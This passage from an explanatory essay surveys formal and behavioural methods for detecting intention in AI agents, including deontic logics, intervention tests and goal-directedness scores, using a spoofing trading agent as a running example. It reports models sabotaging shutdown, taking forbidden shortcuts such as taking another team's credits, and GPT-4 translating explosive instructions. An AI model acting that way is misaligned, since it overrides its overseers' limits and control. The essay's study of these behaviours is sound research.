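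The logics also describe duties under uncertainty. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) starts from the idea that a doctor who doesn't know how to stop a patient's bleeding should be excused for failing. An objective duty depends on which action is actually best, and a subjective duty on which is best across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Suppose a trading agent can't distinguish a market where its large orders mislead people from one where they do more good than harm. In the first market, it has an objective duty not to post them but no subjective one. Ramírez Abarca ranks blame on four levels, where failing in both duties is the highest and failing only in an objective duty is the third. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) extends the approach to agents whose beliefs are probabilities.

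### From a decision process to a duty

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turn such a process into a stit model by unrolling it from its starting state. Every visit to a state becomes a new moment, and every action becomes the set of histories it leaves open. A history's value is the total reward along it, with later rewards counting for less. The best action at a moment is then the one that maximizes expected reward in the original process.

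In their logic, an agent ought to see to it that φ if every optimal action guarantees φ. The 2024 paper extends this to whole policies. An agent has a *strategic obligation* if every optimal policy, followed forever, guarantees φ. φ can include probabilities and time, as in "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never enters the playground".

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check for an obligation with a program that first computes an optimal policy. The program then removes every action this policy doesn't use and passes what remains to a standard verification tool. They tried it on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than 3 million possible transitions. They tested 20 formulas. For the seven whose times they report, checking the obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor.

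The program establishes what an agent ought to do according to its rewards, which may not be what a trained network does. An inspector with a frozen policy could skip the first step and verify that policy directly. The inspector would still need a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a real market. The cart experiment used an approximation built from recorded runs.

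If the policy that earns the most reward breaks an obligation, a second program changes the policy but not the rewards. The main example is a drone carrying hazardous material to a hospital in strong wind. Each move takes the drone in the intended direction 70% of the time and in one of the other directions otherwise. The shortest route goes past a playground, which the drone must avoid with probability at least 0.75.

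The researchers compared three ways of changing the policy:

- **Mixing two policies.** They tried 100 steps between the policy most likely to avoid the playground and the one with the highest reward. None of the mixtures that met the requirement earned more than the safest policy itself.
- **Pursuing both aims at once.** Each update moved the policy in the average of two directions, one that increased reward and one that increased safety. The drone avoided the playground almost always, but its expected reward fell from a maximum of 142 to just under 110.
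- **Alternating.** The program improved safety whenever the probability was below 0.75, and reward otherwise. The probability settled around 0.75, with an expected reward of almost 120.

They also tested the alternating method on 24 random grids where the agent didn't know the rewards in advance and had to avoid valuable coins. The chance of compliance rose towards the required 75% but levelled off below it. An agent that learned only from reward, with a filter blocking forbidden moves, did much worse. Without the filter, it would have complied less than 20% of the time on average.

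The same logic can express what an agent should do after breaking a rule. For example, if an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and has failed to, it ought to order more medicine. This is awkward when applied to spoofing, because an agent that has wrongly posted a misleading order should presumably withdraw it at once, which is also what a spoofer does.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a method meant to satisfy the constraint at every step. It starts from a compliant policy and goes through the states one at a time. In each state it keeps only the actions that leave a high enough probability of compliance, then picks the most rewarding one. They prove that the method ends at a *local optimum*, a compliant policy that no permitted change in a single state would improve.

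The method can stop at a poor local optimum. In a six-state test, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Random changes helped it escape local optima, but under a stricter constraint on the same test, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

The proof that every update keeps the policy compliant also appears to have a gap. The method tests an action's probability of compliance from the state where the agent takes it, but the constraint applies from the starting state. Suppose an agent must reach its goal with a probability of at least 50%. Its first move leads half the time to a dead end, and otherwise to a state from which it currently always reaches the goal. An action in that state with a 60% chance of success passes the test, but switching to it lowers the overall chance of reaching the goal from 50% to 30%. Anyone using the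 method should check the finished policy from the starting state, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

### When a profitable offence becomes a duty

Deriving duties from optimal behaviour has an alarming result in the decoy example. Showing the decoy earns more on average than the plain sale, so it is the only optimal action. The agent therefore *ought* to see to it that a misleading order appears, and that the price rises with probability at least 0.8.

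Shea-Blymyer and Abbas avoid acting on such a conclusion by separating the agent's mission from its ethical obligations. The rewards describe the mission, while the designers write the obligations themselves and treat them as non-negotiable. If a check finds that the agent has a duty to show the decoy, that result is therefore best understood as a warning about the rewards.

Makarova and Abbas make the separation explicit by supposing a second, hidden reward, under which the best behaviour is whatever the norm requires. The agent should maximize its ordinary reward, but only among the policies that are optimal under the hidden one. An offence then can't become a duty by being profitable, because duties come from the hidden reward.

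Nobody has the hidden reward, however, and Makarova and Abbas acknowledge a circularity. Some norms may be impossible to express as rewards for individual steps. Someone would then have to specify which histories are best, and the natural way to do that is to write the norm as a logical formula. But the basic idea of obligation in these logics was to derive duty from value, and that derivation is unnecessary if the formula comes first. In practice the norm is an input, just as intentions are in Ramírez Abarca's logic.

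A regulator would still have to write a suitable norm for spoofing. Suppose it required the agent to withdraw a large order untraded with probability at most 0.5. The decoy agent and the market maker both withdraw theirs 90% of the time, so both would have to change. A ban on selling while a large buy order stands would stop the decoy agent, but it would also catch honest traders who have orders on both sides of the market. These formulas describe states and their probabilities, not a policy's reason for choosing an action. They can regulate conduct, as the EU's rule on misleading orders does, but anyone enforcing the American ban must establish the purpose by other means.

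## Testing intention by changing the environment

An investigator can also test for an agent's purpose by experiment. If the decoy agent posts its order because the order raises the price, it should stop posting in a market where the price rises anyway. Ward and colleagues base a behavioural definition of intention on this idea. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy, without needing to know the agent's utility or beliefs.

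### The definition and the equivalence theorem

The definition represents an agent by a *policy oracle*, Γ, which maps each version of the environment to the policy the agent would follow in it. Suppose the agent follows π in its ordinary environment M, so that Γ(M) = π. It *behaviourally intends* to cause the outcomes of a set of variables **O** in a setting e if there is a set **Y** that includes **O**, and a collection **W** of settings for the variables in **Y**, such that

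Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{**Y**π|**W**}).

The environment on the right is the ordinary one, except that in the chosen settings each variable in **Y** takes the value π would give it, whatever the agent actually does. As in the utility-based definition, e must be among the settings chosen for every variable in **O**, and no smaller choice of variables or settings may be enough.

In the changed market for the decoy agent, the price rises whenever a decoy would have raised it, whether or not the agent shows one. The decoy is still worth $3.00, but the plain sale is now worth $4.00. An agent that responds only to money switches to the plain sale, so it behaviourally intends the price rise.

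Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the utility-based one under two assumptions:

1. The agent is *robustly optimal*: under every intervention, it follows a policy with the highest possible expected utility.
2. It prefers π to an alternative only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof relies on π being worth the same in both environments, since guaranteeing what π would have produced anyway makes no difference to an agent that follows it. Suppose the agent switches to π′ in the changed environment. Because the agent is optimal, π′ must be worth at least as much there as π, which is the inequality that defines intention in terms of utility. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds. An optimal agent then abandons π if π′ is strictly better in the changed environment, and the second assumption makes it abandon π if the two are equally good. The argument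 also requires π′ to be one of the reference policies, so an investigator who compares the decoy only with the plain sale may miss a switch to something else.

The market maker's case depends on the second assumption. If its purchases are guaranteed, it earns $1.00 whether or not it posts an order. Under Ward and colleagues' assumption, it stops posting, and the test correctly finds that it intended to buy. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, instead suppose that an agent settles ties by a fixed order of preference among policies. The market maker would then stop only if it ranked doing nothing first. A tester can avoid the problem by charging one cent per order, which breaks the tie without changing what the market maker does in the ordinary market.

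Robust optimality is a much stronger requirement, and no real system meets it exactly. Without it, the behavioural definition can be too permissive, because it counts any change of policy as a sign of intention. For example, a trading system might switch to a cautious routine whenever its market looks unfamiliar. Guaranteeing almost any unusual outcome would make it switch, so under the definition it would have intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may cover a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents.

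### The CoinRun agents

Ward and colleagues' first demonstration reinterprets earlier experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to collect it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

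Ward and colleagues infer that the agent trained with a fixed coin did not intend to get it, because the agent still ran to the end when the coin was put in its path. They infer that the agent trained with varied coin positions did intend to get the coin, because it changed course. They concede that they did not check every set of outcomes, so their result for the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own.

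However, moving the coin does not guarantee that the agent gets it. An agent that intends to get the coin must still walk to it, and will take a different route if the coin is somewhere else. A test closer to the definition would credit the agent with the coin at the start of the level, in a way it can observe, and check whether it still makes the journey.

The first agent was also not clearly indifferent to coins. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. A follow-up paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected 59.13% of them, 3.63 percentage points above the baseline. The paper suggests that the surplus may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer passes more coins. A success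 rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often an indifferent agent would get the coin.

It can also be unclear which part of the agent to test. Langosco and colleagues used an algorithm that trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly affect them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. An investigator who inferred the agent's aims from the critic's estimates would have been wrong about what the agent did.

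### The GPT-4 dialogues

An investigator can use a language model as a rough policy oracle without retraining it, by describing a changed environment in the prompt. Ward and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

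In another dialogue, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. The researchers then added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 steered the conversation towards monkeys first and moved on once the user said the word, so the test also detected that GPT-4 intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

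The last example is more doubtful. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so the definition implies that it had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

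Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user about explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the added sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. In that case the teaching may have been intentional.

In both interpretations, GPT-4 refuses because the user mentioned C-4, and the guarantee has no effect. Somebody who translates a text to inform a reader, and then learns that the reader already knows its contents, would stop because the work is pointless, not because it is dangerous. The definition misses this difference because it depends only on whether the policy changes, not on how it changes. A simple control would be to have the user say that they do *not* know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee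 could not be the reason. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) proposes a test to separate the two kinds of influence, which measures whether an agent's actions change with the decisive fact and stay the same when irrelevant cues change.

### Experiments with language models since 2024

Experiments in 2025 had the same difficulty. Language models working on simple maths tasks often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) report in *Instrumental Choices* that a follow-up analysis attributed much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

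Their own study varies one feature of a task at a time. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model must keep a budget shortfall from slowing a cloud service, and can do so by taking credits from another team. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, and took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 runs.

When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it was useless, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This is the most relevant comparison, and it suggests that the models mostly took the shortcut because it was useful. Another version forbade the shortcut but also blocked the official procedure, so the task could only be completed by using the shortcut. Its use rose from 4 runs in 210 to 37. In the budget task, one model transferred 500 credits from the other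 team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling the models that success was critical did not change how often they took the shortcut.

These experiments make an outcome useless, whereas Ward and colleagues' definition guarantees the outcome. Both aim to remove the agent's reason for acting. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in a simple maze in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, read a text map and moved one square at a time. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs.

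The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the model usually collected the key to open the door. But the key still attracted the model, since 75% of its moves off the best route were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key that lay on one of them in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. The behavioural definition cannot express such a mixture, because it depends only on whether the policy changed.

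Other researchers doubt that behaviour alone can establish a motive. Gerson Kroiz and Aditya Singh (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, point out that many motives can lead to the same action and that artificial test environments can mislead. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of a model that deletes important files because its instructions conflict. *Model Incrimination* therefore starts an investigation by listing possible causes of the behaviour, including innocent ones such as confusion. For a trading agent, the innocent causes should include a bug and a habit learned in an earlier market.

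### Frozen policies that cannot observe the change

The map given to Arghal and colleagues' model showed that there was no door. Most trading policies receive much narrower information. The frozen Q-learning agent observes nothing about its market and picks whichever of its two actions has the higher stored value. An investigator could guarantee the price rise or prevent it, and the agent would still show the decoy. Under the behavioural definition, applied directly to this frozen policy, the agent therefore intends nothing.

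Kenton and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing two kinds of intervention. An agent can adapt to a *pre-policy* intervention because the change happens before it settles on a policy. A *post-policy* intervention comes afterwards, when it is too late to adapt. Their example is a mouse on an icy track of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but slips the wrong way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

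0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter makes the left square the likelier place for the cheese and runs many trials, the mouse learns to go left. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, without warning, the mouse goes right as usual. Its failure to react doesn't mean that it has no interest in cheese.

The same contrast appears in the decoy example. "Retrained" here means trained again from scratch in the changed market, with the same reward.

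| Market | Decoy earns | Plain sale earns | Retrained policy | Unaware frozen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.00 | $0 | Shows the decoy | Shows the decoy |
| Price rise guaranteed | $3.00 | $4.00 | Sells plainly | Shows the decoy |
| No price response | −$1.00 | $0 | Sells plainly | Shows the decoy |

In all three markets, the market maker earns $1.00 if it posts an order and nothing if it doesn't, so it keeps posting whether or not it is retrained. A frozen decoy agent that is given no information about the change also keeps posting, so its behavior is identical to the market maker's. A firm that ran only this test would clear both agents.

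### Changing what the policy observes

A tester can sometimes inform a frozen policy about the change through its inputs. Suppose one input reports how often prices have recently risen after large buy orders, and the firm trained the agent in markets where this frequency, r, varied widely. The decoy is worth

100 × $0.05 × r − $1.00 = $5r − $1.00,

so a well-trained policy shows the decoy when r is above 20% and sells plainly when it is below. The tester can leave the weights alone, feed the policy different values of r, and look for the switch. The market maker's decision should not depend on r.

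The switching point also shows how the agent weighs its reasons. If it switches at 20%, the risk of unwanted purchases counts against the decoy as much as a one-in-five chance of a price rise counts in its favour. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses policy oracles similarly to argue that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned a causal model of their environment. Its algorithm mixes two versions of an environment in varying proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's decision changes.

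This method tests the network that actually trades, and the tester only needs to be able to run it and know what its inputs mean. But it works only if the network needed the relevant input to earn full reward in training. If r was always 80% in training, the network could ignore it without losing any reward, and its response to 10% would be arbitrary. The first CoinRun agent had the same problem, because the coin was visible on the screen but its location never varied during training.

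Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a game where an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. It could see every key and chest, but during training every key had been useful.

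A policy that behaves the same after an input changes may have a different aim, or it may not have learned to use that input. A tester should therefore first confirm that the policy responds sensibly to the input in cases where the right response is known.

### Retraining and the boundaries of the agent

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because the policy learns about the changed environment from its rewards. But it produces a different network from the one under investigation. Whether the result applies to the original network depends on what counts as the agent.

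Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. If somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat and its designers together would be an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

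They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The decoy agent fits this description well. Its frozen policy shows the decoy because training rewarded it for doing so, and most of that reward came from the price rise. Retraining tests this explanation directly. A court might be reluctant to explain an order placed in June with evidence about a training run that ended in March, but it is hard to see where else to find a reason when the policy has only two stored numbers.

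The two answers can differ widely, as they do in CoinRun. The training process rewarded only the coin, and when Langosco and colleagues varied the coin's position during training, it produced agents that went to the coin. If we treat the process as an agent, it was aiming at the coin, but the network it produced from levels with a fixed coin was aiming, if at anything, at the right-hand end of the level. Retraining would therefore mislead us about what that network does when the coin is elsewhere. Retraining seems the better test of conduct in conditions like those of training, but to learn about conduct in new conditions we have to test the frozen network itself.

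Retraining is also random, so two runs with the same reward in the same market can produce different policies. A single change in behavior after retraining is therefore weak evidence. The tester should retrain several times in both the ordinary market and the changed one. If most policies trained in the ordinary market never show a decoy, the suspect policy was a fluke, and retraining is a poor way to learn about it.

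Continuing to train the existing policy would take less computation than starting again, but guaranteeing an outcome can then give a false negative. Suppose the Q-learning agent resumes training with its old estimates and a step size of 0.1. If decoys no longer affect the price, the decoy's estimate falls from $3.00 towards −$1.00. On average, it drops below the plain sale's $0 after 14 trials, and the agent switches. If the price rise is guaranteed instead, the decoy still earns $3.00, and the agent can learn that plain sales now earn $4.00 only by making them. It needs about 14 plain sales before their estimate exceeds the decoy's. If it makes one plain sale in every hundred sales, this takes about 1,400 sales, and an agent that never explores would not switch at all.

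Both kinds of intervention can miss an aim if the agent has another sufficient reason for the same action. If the exchange pays the $3 rebate for large orders, a retrained agent still shows the decoy whether the tester guarantees the price rise or abolishes it. The agent switches only when the tester guarantees both the rise and the rebate. Ten possible outcomes would make 1,023 combinations, each requiring several training runs, even before considering individual settings, so in practice somebody has to choose which combinations to test.

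Kenton and colleagues also use retraining to test whether an agent values an outcome for its own sake or only as a means. They cut the outcome off from its consequences and check whether the retrained agent still adapts to changes in it. If the decoy agent received a fixed price for its shares, a price rise would earn it nothing. A retrained policy would then sell without decoys, however strongly other traders reacted to them, so the agent values the rise only as a means to profit.

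Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, but this may not work as intended. Kenton and colleagues object that engineers usually fit the predictive model to users' past behaviour. If users began to respond differently to recommendations, the fitted model would change, then the reward, then the policy, so the recommender would still be adapting to its influence on them. A trading firm could have the same problem if it rewarded its agent using a price forecast fitted to old data that included price rises caused by decoys.

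### Counterfactuals and simulators

All these tests require someone to create the changed environment. Ward and colleagues assume that the investigator and the agent share a causal model and that the investigator can make enough interventions. Trading records alone are not enough. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) argues that, for AI agents in general, records of past runs can suggest where an intervention might matter but can't establish its effect. The paper instead randomises interventions while the agent is running. This would be awkward on a live exchange, because the investigator would have to move the price to guarantee a rise, which is roughly what the law forbids.

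Even unlimited randomised experiments might not be enough. To guarantee the price rise only on the occasions when a decoy would have caused it, the tester must know which occasions those are. But an experiment can't both show and withhold the decoy on the same occasion, so when the agent sells without one, nobody can see how other traders would have reacted to it.

Suppose experiments in a more realistic market find that the price rises after 80% of decoys and 30% of plain sales. At least two explanations fit these figures:

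| What the price would do | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise with or without a decoy | 30% | 10% |
| Rise only with a decoy | 50% | 70% |
| Rise only without a decoy | 0% | 20% |
| Not rise in either case | 20% | 0% |

In the second explanation, a decoy sometimes makes other traders suspicious and prevents a rise that would otherwise have happened. Of every 80 rises that follow a decoy, the decoy caused 50 (62.5%) in the first explanation and 70 (87.5%) in the second. Repeating the experiment can't show which explanation is right. An agent can't intentionally cause a rise that would have happened anyway, so the number of rises it could have intended also depends on which explanation is right.

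The tester may not need this information for a question about the price in general. The decoy agent's gain is a simple sum, so the tester can use the 80% figure alone to calculate what a plain sale would earn if the rise were guaranteed. If the number of shares the agent could sell also varied with other traders' mood, the tester would have to know how often a rise would have coincided with strong demand.

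A simulator can supply the missing facts. Simulated markets get their chance events from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), likewise generates each level deterministically from a seed. In a market simulator, a tester can run an episode with the decoy and record the price, then rerun the same seed with a plain sale and impose the recorded price on the occasions they have chosen. Doing this throughout training produces the changed environment that the definition requires, but each episode has to be run twice.

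Each simulated trader must get the same random numbers at the same moments in the two runs. If all the traders draw from one sequence, an extra order can shift every later draw, and an unrelated trader may then behave differently for no economic reason. Giving each trader its own random numbers for each moment prevents this.

However, a replay is exact only for the simulated market. A programmer could build one simulator on the first explanation in the table and another on the second. Both would reproduce the experimental figures of 80% and 30% and give a definite result for every seed, but their results would differ on which price rises the decoy caused. A tester with only one simulator could easily mistake its programmer's assumption for a fact about the market. It would be safer to run the test in several simulators that fit the data equally well and report the range of results, here 62.5%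 to 87.5%.

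## Scoring how far a policy is directed at an outcome

Testing a policy by changing its environment gives a yes-or-no answer and often requires retraining. Scoring the existing policy avoids the retraining and shows how strongly it is directed at an outcome. One score compares the probability of the outcome under the policy with the highest probability the agent could have achieved. Another measures how well one can predict the agent's actions by assuming that it wants the outcome.

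### Between the best and the worst policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their method for use after an accident, when an investigator has the policy and a record of the states that led to the harm. The method has five steps:

1. Model the environment as a Markov decision process and mark the states in which the event has happened.
2. For each state on the record, calculate the highest and lowest probability of the event that any policy could achieve from there (P_max and P_min), and the probability under the actual policy (P_π). A probabilistic model checker does this exactly.
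3. Calculate the *intention quotient* ρ, which places the policy between the two extremes, and the *scope of agency* σ, which measures how much the agent could affect the event:

   ρ = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

   σ = P_max − P_min

4. Average both over the record. The average of ρ gives each state a weight equal to its σ, so the moments when the agent had most influence count most.
5. Compare the averages with thresholds. If σ is high enough, a high ρ counts as evidence of intentional behaviour and a low ρ as evidence of the opposite. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the investigator adds similar scenarios and repeats the calculation, up to some limit.

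For example, suppose a driver could make the probability of a collision as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and its policy makes it 70%. Its scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75.

The investigator can exclude unrealistic policies from the comparison. A car that never moves would hit almost nobody, so comparing drivers with it would make ordinary driving look aggressive.

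The added scenarios are counterfactual. In the version from Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, they repeat the recorded movements in different surroundings, such as on a drier road. Each scenario must be possible in the model and must still end in the event.

### Three drivers and a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated street 60 metres long, where a car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The road is slippery, and a parked truck hides the pedestrian. The model has about 120,000 states. The researchers required a scope of agency of at least 0.5, and treated an intention quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intent and 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

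On the original record, the car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18. Almost any driver would probably have hit the pedestrian in those conditions, so the collision was weak evidence of this car's intent. The program then added scenarios, five at a time, that varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. With 20 scenarios added, the average intention quotient reached 0.84 and the average scope of agency 0.50, just enough for a finding of intent. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary processor.

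The researchers then compared this driver with two others. The thesis explains what each was built to do:

| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives down the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

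The scores match the drivers' designs, which is encouraging, but Cano Córdoba wrote all three drivers by hand and describes the thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices". Nobody has checked whether the scores agree with people's judgements about intent. The study also did not include a neural network, which an investigator would have to translate into a policy over the model's states before scoring it.

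The thesis suggests that a mid-range score, such as the second driver's, can represent recklessness or negligence. It also suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, with a stricter one for criminal cases. This adjustment would be a mistake if it treated the score as a probability of guilt. An intention quotient of 0.95 means that the policy came close to making the event as likely as possible, not that there is a 95% chance the agent was aiming at it.

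A fault can also produce a high score. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so the car speeds up to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30. It scores as intentionally speeding in slow areas, although it is following the limit its camera reads. Cano Córdoba argues that for other road users such a car is equivalent to one that speeds on purpose. This is a good reason to take the car off the road, but a prosecutor under the spoofing ban has to prove actual purpose.

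### Decoys of different sizes

In the original decoy example, the agent can only show the decoy or sell without it. Showing it gives the highest possible probability of a price rise (80%), an unwanted purchase (10%) and a withdrawal (90%), so the intention quotient is 1 for all three. Under the thresholds from the car study, the agent counts as intending to raise the price and to withdraw the order. The test is inconclusive for the purchase because the scope of agency is only 0.1.

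The market maker, choosing between posting its order and doing nothing, gets the same scores. The method therefore classifies the price rise as intended, even though the market maker doesn't care about it, and is inconclusive about the purchase, which is the market maker's only goal.

The thesis also defines commitment, but this definition doesn't separate the two agents either. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point on, its intention quotient stays high for as long as the event is neither almost certain nor almost impossible. Both agents already have a quotient of 1 for the withdrawal when they post their orders.

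The method can also fail to detect an aim. Suppose the agent can choose the size of its decoy. A larger decoy is more likely to raise the price, but also more likely to attract a seller.

| Choice | Price rises | Somebody sells to it | Gain if a purchase costs $10 | Gain if a purchase costs $20 | Intention quotient for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sale | 0% | 0% | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Small decoy | 50% | 1% | $2.40 | **$2.30** | 0.56 |
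| Standard decoy | 80% | 10% | **$3.00** | $2.00 | 0.89 |
| Largest decoy | 90% | 20% | $2.50 | $0.50 | 1.00 |

If an unwanted purchase costs $10, the agent earns most with the standard decoy. Its intention quotient is 0.8/0.9 = 0.89, which counts as evidence of intent. If a purchase costs $20, the agent switches to the small decoy and its quotient is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, which is inconclusive. Yet the only reason to show the small decoy is to move the price, since without the price rise the agent would lose $0.20 on average.

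According to the thesis, an agent may pursue an outcome imperfectly because its training stopped early, because it has other goals, or because it learned in a slightly different environment. The second reason applies to the small decoy. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the small decoy, but also the driver who ignored the pedestrian. If an investigator instead left the larger decoys out of the comparison, perhaps because the exchange limits order sizes, the small decoy's score would rise to 1. The score therefore depends heavily on which policies the investigator considers realistic.

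The score treats known side effects the same way as aims. The bystander's loss follows 99% of price rises, whatever the size of the decoy, so its quotient with the standard decoy is also 0.89. In this respect, the score is closer to a measure of oblique intent than of direct intent.

### Predictability as evidence of a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in saying a system has goals when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), based on this idea.

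The calculation starts with a hypothesis about what the agent wants, written as a utility function U. Real agents make mistakes, so the method considers every level of competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, it takes the most random policy that reaches it, because a less random one would build in assumptions that the hypothesis does not support. In a Markov decision process, these policies form a family π_β. At β = 0 the policy picks actions at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. For a single decision,

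π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × E[U | a, s]).

The score compares the best predictor in this family with a random guess among the n available actions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and the logarithms are natural.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate MEG with a mouse that can smell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a predictor that gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

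Multiplying all the utilities by ten or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any outcome the agent can't influence. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions, because a longer record offers more chances to show a pattern. Comparing raw scores from tasks of different lengths would therefore be misleading.

An investigator who doesn't know the agent's utility function can search over many utility functions and take the highest score, or restrict the search to functions of chosen variables. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if one set of variables carries all of the agent's influence on a later outcome, the agent scores at least as high for that set as for the outcome. In the decoy example, the price rise and the purchase together carry all of the agent's influence on its gain. An investigator could therefore detect the agent's goal-directedness without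 seeing its accounts, but couldn't tell from the theorem which of the two variables it comes from.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. They first made a good policy worse by replacing some of its moves with random ones. The score for the environment's own reward fell from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.5 with 40%, and was close to zero with 90%.

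In the second experiment they used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the utility function unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell, because more policies do well on an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was trying to succeed. The other score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. A regulator could misread this result, since a high score for a narrow goal can simply mean that the agent took the easiest route to a broader one.

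In the first row, the search over many utility functions produced a lower score than the true reward alone. The search used a neural network, which can miss the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.
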